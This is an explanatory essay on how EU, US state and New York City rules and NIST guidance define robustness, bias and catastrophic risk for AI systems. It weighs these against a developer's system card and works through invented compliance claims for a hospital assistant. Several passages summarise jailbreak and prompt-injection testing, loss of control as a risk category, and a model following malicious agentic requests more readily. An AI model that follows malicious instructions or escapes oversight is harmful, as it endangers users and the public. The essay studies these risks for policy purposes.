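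Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that one paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while the other requires it to be simply "resilient" to attacks. "As possible" could be read as stricter, because everything feasible must be done, or as more lenient, because nothing beyond that is required. The requirement on attacks sounds absolute, but the same paragraph says that protective measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues take this as an acceptance that no system can resist every attack.

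*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into more concrete checks for anyone who has to assess compliance. The checks for resilience to faults include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately injected faults and backup components. The only check for attacks is whether anyone has tested the system adversarially. An assistant that gave dangerous answers to 60% of reworded queries in such a test would pass that check as written, because it requires only that the testing took place. The list helps identify what a developer has neglected, but a hospital would still have to ask for the test results.

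### Data, bias and the impact ratio

For groups, the Act mostly regulates the data. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to reduce them. These rules make a low error rate for group C more likely but don't require one. Even with plenty of data from group C, the assistant could still answer its questions badly, for example because those patients take more medicines at once. Annex IV, which Nolte and colleagues also discuss, comes closest to requiring a worst-group figure. It requires the technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve, but it sets no minimum.

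New York City's bias-audit rule, Local Law 144, is much more specific about the measurement. It covers software that substantially assists decisions on hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

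The rule sets no minimum ratio. Lawyers often compare the result with four-fifths, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines issued in 1978, but an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies with the city's rule once it publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids noisy figures but leaves the tool's treatment of those groups unreported.

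An impact ratio describes who gets selected but doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people. A ratio based on successes can also look reassuring, as with the bar-exam model. The assistant is 98% accurate for group A and 88% accurate for group C. That gives a ratio of 0.90, well above four-fifths, although group C's error rate is six times group A's.

### Laws about the worst outcome

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are powerful enough for their harmful effects to spread widely across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties began to apply as scheduled in August 2025. Under the article, testing worst-case inputs is a way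 to find worst-case outcomes, so a test that finds many jailbreaks provides only part of the evidence. The developer must also consider what someone could do with the model's answers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments.

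New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments aligned the definition with California's, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

The faulty update could harm 50,000 patients, a thousand times California's figure, but it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under these definitions because it involves no weapon, crime or escape from control. The words "single incident" also exclude the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes. The thresholds cover only the amount of harm. They determine which dangers a developer must consider, but the developer decides how likely such a danger must be to stop a release.

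| Rule | Concerns | Requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Errors and faults | A system "as resilient as possible" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Attacks | Resilience, with measures that suit the risks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Groups | Representative data and a search for bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
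| New York City, Local Law 144 | Groups | A yearly audit and published impact ratios | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Outcomes | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Outcomes | A published framework and risk summaries | January 2026 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Outcomes | Duties similar to California's | January 2027 |

The duties also fall on different companies. If a small firm builds the assistant on a language model rented from a large developer, Article 55 and the state laws apply to the developer, but Articles 10 and 15 apply to the small firm, which may know very little about how the model was trained. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with staff from an Italian bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, using recruitment software as their example. They found that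 such a firm may be unable to collect the evidence it needs because the developer keeps the information secret. The firm can still test the finished product on its own users, and those tests provide the more important evidence for group C.

### Is the law too vague?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI Act's treatment of robustness gives developers too little guidance. They say that nobody can test robustness without first specifying which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The European standard on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish.

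Two studies tested medical systems that classify images with the same general type of neural network. One tested a system that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other took a system trained to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it still worked on American patients. Both studies compared the same measure of accuracy before and after the change, and both sets of researchers could reasonably say they had tested robustness. But the first study doesn't show how well the cancer system would work on another country's patients, and the second doesn't show whether someone could deliberately fool the tuberculosis system.

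Gardhouse and colleagues describe a less serious case in which a system performed much worse with different users. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in the company's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details. If a developer follows an official "harmonised" standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough, because most are meant to cover every industry and the ones on robustness deal almost entirely with neural networks. The standards were originally due in April 2025, but by the time of the paper the standards bodies expected to finish in early 2026. Tamponi and colleagues propose general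 standards for shared principles and terms, more detailed ones for each field, and a public collection of test methods that developers can add to as technology changes.

There are good reasons to keep the law itself broad. The same article has to cover recruitment software and cancer detection, so any single legal limit on successful attacks would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) list 23 duties in the Act that bear on robustness, safety or security, many with undefined qualifiers such as "suitable" or "effective". They say this makes compliance difficult, but also that rapid technical progress could make detailed standards obsolete. If a legislature had written the best attack of 2023 into law, developers would now have to pass a test that real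 attackers no longer use. The near-perfect scores that several defences achieved against fixed lists of attacks show how misleading such a test can be.

It is probably best to keep the duty broad and make the developer's claim specific. A word like "appropriate" does little harm if the developer has to publish what it tested, how and with what result, because others can then argue that the testing wasn't appropriate. It does more harm if the developer can decide this privately and publish only the conclusion.

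Even the two questions that Tamponi and colleagues ask wouldn't be enough for the hospital. The researchers treat robustness as stability, measured by comparing a system's performance before and after a disturbance. If the assistant's error rate for group C is 12% in ordinary use and still 12% when questions are reworded, it is stable by this measure but serves those patients badly. Stability also doesn't measure how much harm an error does.

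The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair, with harmful bias managed" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. It puts robustness under a fourth, "valid and reliable", but mentions adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". An organisation that follows the framework therefore can't offer good results against adversarial attacks as proof of fairness. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict, but sets no thresholds for any of them.

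### One developer's evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, shows what a leading developer currently reports. A system card describes the tests a developer ran before releasing a model. These are the main results from the card's summary that bear on the three senses of "worst case".

| Sense | Subject | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst input | Prompt injection | Similar to or better than the earlier Opus 5 on every evaluation reported | Anthropic |
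| Worst input | Jailbreaks in cybersecurity | No evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak | Anthropic |
| Worst-served group | Political even-handedness | Slightly better than Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| Worst-served group | Election integrity | Slightly lower than Opus 5, within the margin of error | Anthropic |
| Worst outcome | Chemical and biological weapons | Could help make known weapons, but does not reach the threshold for novel ones | Anthropic |
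| Worst outcome | Speeding up AI research | No sustained doubling of the pace of development | Anthropic, with outside tests by METR |
| Worst outcome | Harm from a misaligned model | Risk of catastrophe "low" | Anthropic |

The results on attacks are mostly comparisons. They support the conclusion that Opus 5.5 resists the tested prompt injections at least about as well as its predecessor, which is useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade. A new customer can't learn from them how often an attack will succeed. The search for jailbreaks found none, which doesn't prove that none exist, although a long and skilled search is better evidence than a short one.

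The card reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of the model as an agent that writes code or operates a computer, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared, and the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so they measure the model, not the service customers buy. In longer conversations, the model improved at handling requests about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, and an overall score for harmful requests could have hidden both changes.

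Short summaries tend to lose such details. Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", while the card's wording is "similarly or better". The announcement does say that Anthropic's alignment testing still has limits.

For worst outcomes, the card gives a conclusion for each of several dangers. On biology, Anthropic reasons that the model still has several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. This supports a judgement about what the model can do, but not about how likely an attack is. The "low" rating for misalignment is harder to interpret because it has no number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, discusses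 the change in this rating from "very low" to "low". Readers can see that the company has become more worried, but not whether it thinks the risk has grown twofold or a hundredfold.

The outside evidence in the table comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and it is narrower than the announcement's phrase "tested before release by external evaluators" might suggest. METR (2026) asked only whether AI was dramatically accelerating AI research at Anthropic. It states that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy or whether the model had any particular alignment properties, so its work supports one row of the table. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It received no payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

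The card's summary covers the worst-served group least. Its results on political even-handedness show whether the model treats opposing views alike, and those on election integrity concern its behaviour in connection with elections, but neither gives an error rate for any group of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, also included a question-answering benchmark for bias. Such a benchmark can reveal whether a model relies on stereotypes, but a model that never does could still misunderstand one group's questions about medicines more often than another's.

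Anthropic could reasonably reply that it can't test every group in every product built with its model. Only the firm that builds the hospital's assistant knows who the patients are. But Anthropic could still compare the model's accuracy across languages, dialects and levels of education, which affect nearly every product. It has little legal reason to do so, since California requires reports on catastrophic risk but not on unequal service.

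### Three complete claims

Suppose the developer has improved the assistant and tested it again. The claim "This assistant is robust and safe" then needs to be split into three separate claims. Each must state the range of cases, the measure, the limit it must meet, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty, all in a form that a buyer can check. Most statements about worst cases omit these five things. All the figures below are invented.

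The claim about worst inputs could read: "The adversary knows the assistant's design but not its parameters, and may send up to 1,000 rewordings of any English query. With attacks available in September 2026, this adversary gets a dangerous answer for fewer than 5% of queries. An outside team spent four weeks adapting its attacks to the assistant and tried them on 2,000 queries from hospital records. Pharmacists confirmed dangerous answers to 50 of them (2.5%). A better attack could succeed more often, and nobody has tested other languages."

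With 2,000 queries, the margin of error around the 2.5% runs from about 1.9% to 3.3%. That range accounts only for random variation in which queries the team drew. No formula gives the chance that someone will invent a better attack next month, so the claim has to name the attacks and the date. A claim that no adversary could exceed 5% would need a proof, and nobody can yet provide one for a system of this kind.

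For groups, the developer could say: "In ordinary use, the assistant gives wrong answers to fewer than 7% of questions from each of groups A, B and C. Pharmacists checked the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each group. Group C had the highest error rate, with 50 wrong answers, or 5%. We have not tested smaller groups within these three or compared how serious the errors were."

Whether a measured error rate of 5% supports the claim depends on the number of questions. With 50 errors in 1,000 questions, the 95% range for group C is roughly 3.8% to 6.5%, which stays under the limit. With 10 errors in 200, the range would be about 2.7% to 9%, which would not support the claim. A subgroup could also be over the limit even if the group's average is 5%, so the developer states in the claim that it has not tested any subgroups.

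The third claim is about faulty updates. "Each update goes to a tenth of the hospitals first, and the release system blocks it everywhere else until staff have checked the results. A faulty update can therefore harm at most 5,000 patients, unless the staff miss the fault. In 20 rehearsals, they found all 20 faults we planted. We do not know how often faulty updates will occur. This claim does not cover a deliberate attack on the release system or harm that develops slowly."

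Twenty successes out of 20 only rule out a miss rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 14%, and the chance of a faulty update were 1 in 10,000 per year, as assumed from the start, the chance of an accident that harmed all 50,000 patients would be about 1 in 70,000 per year. Both the 14% and the 1 in 10,000 could easily be wrong, because faults that engineers plant for a rehearsal may be easier to notice than the ones they make by accident, and the 1 in 10,000 was only assumed. Of the three claims, this one has the weakest evidence about probability, though an inspector can check the block on wider release directly.

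None of the three claims lasts indefinitely. An update can change the assistant's error rates, and a new attack can suddenly make the first claim out of date. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues recommend a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and to known objections, and that engineers revise as they learn of new attacks. They admit that people currently have to build these arguments by hand. That could be a heavy burden for a small firm, but a hospital could start by asking for a date, a version number and a promise to repeat the tests after every major update.

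### Why one score won't do

A hospital manager comparing forty products might prefer a single score for each. One way to get it is to express each result as a percentage of its limit and average the percentages, so that a lower score is better. The table compares the assistant described above with an invented rival.

| | Dangerous rewordings (limit 5%) | Error for group C (limit 7%) | Largest accident if the check works (limit 5,000) | Average share of limit |
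|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.5% | 5% | 5,000 | 74% |
| Rival | 1% | 10% | 2,500 | 71% |

The rival scores better even though it breaks the limit for group C, because its good results elsewhere outweigh that failure. But the patients in group C gain little from the extra resistance to attack if nobody is attacking their hospital. Different weights would reverse the ranking, and experiments can't determine which weights are right, because the weights express how much of one group's accuracy someone is willing to give up for protection against something else.

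Using the highest share instead of the average would catch the problem. The rival would score 143%, since its 10% exceeds the limit of 7%, and the assistant would score 100%. The highest share is a decent warning, but it only works if somebody has already set three sensible limits. It also doesn't show when the evidence behind one figure is much weaker than the evidence behind another, so the manager would still have to read the claims.

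Sometimes no available version meets all three limits, and at present the developer usually chooses what to do. The AI Act asks developers of high-risk systems to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and California lets large developers set the thresholds in their own frameworks. In a small example from the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters block by mistake. Some legitimate users will get worse service for a while so that attackers find it harder to misuse the model. That may well be the right decision, but those users had no part in making it.

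Developers should report which combinations are possible, because nobody else knows the system as well, but they are poorly placed to decide alone who should bear the remaining risk. The hospital knows its patients and is responsible for their care, so it should decide how much extra error in ordinary use is worth accepting for better resistance to attack, after asking patients from group C. It can't make that decision for people outside the hospital. When a failure could harm the public on a large scale, a regulator that answers to the public should set the limit, because those people never agreed to buy the product and can't switch to another one. Under NIST's framework, the resolution of such conflicts depends on the values at stake in each setting, but whoever resolves them should do so openly and be able to justify the result. A hospital that accepts a higher error rate for group C in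 return for fewer dangerous rewordings should therefore be prepared to explain that choice to the patients in group C.
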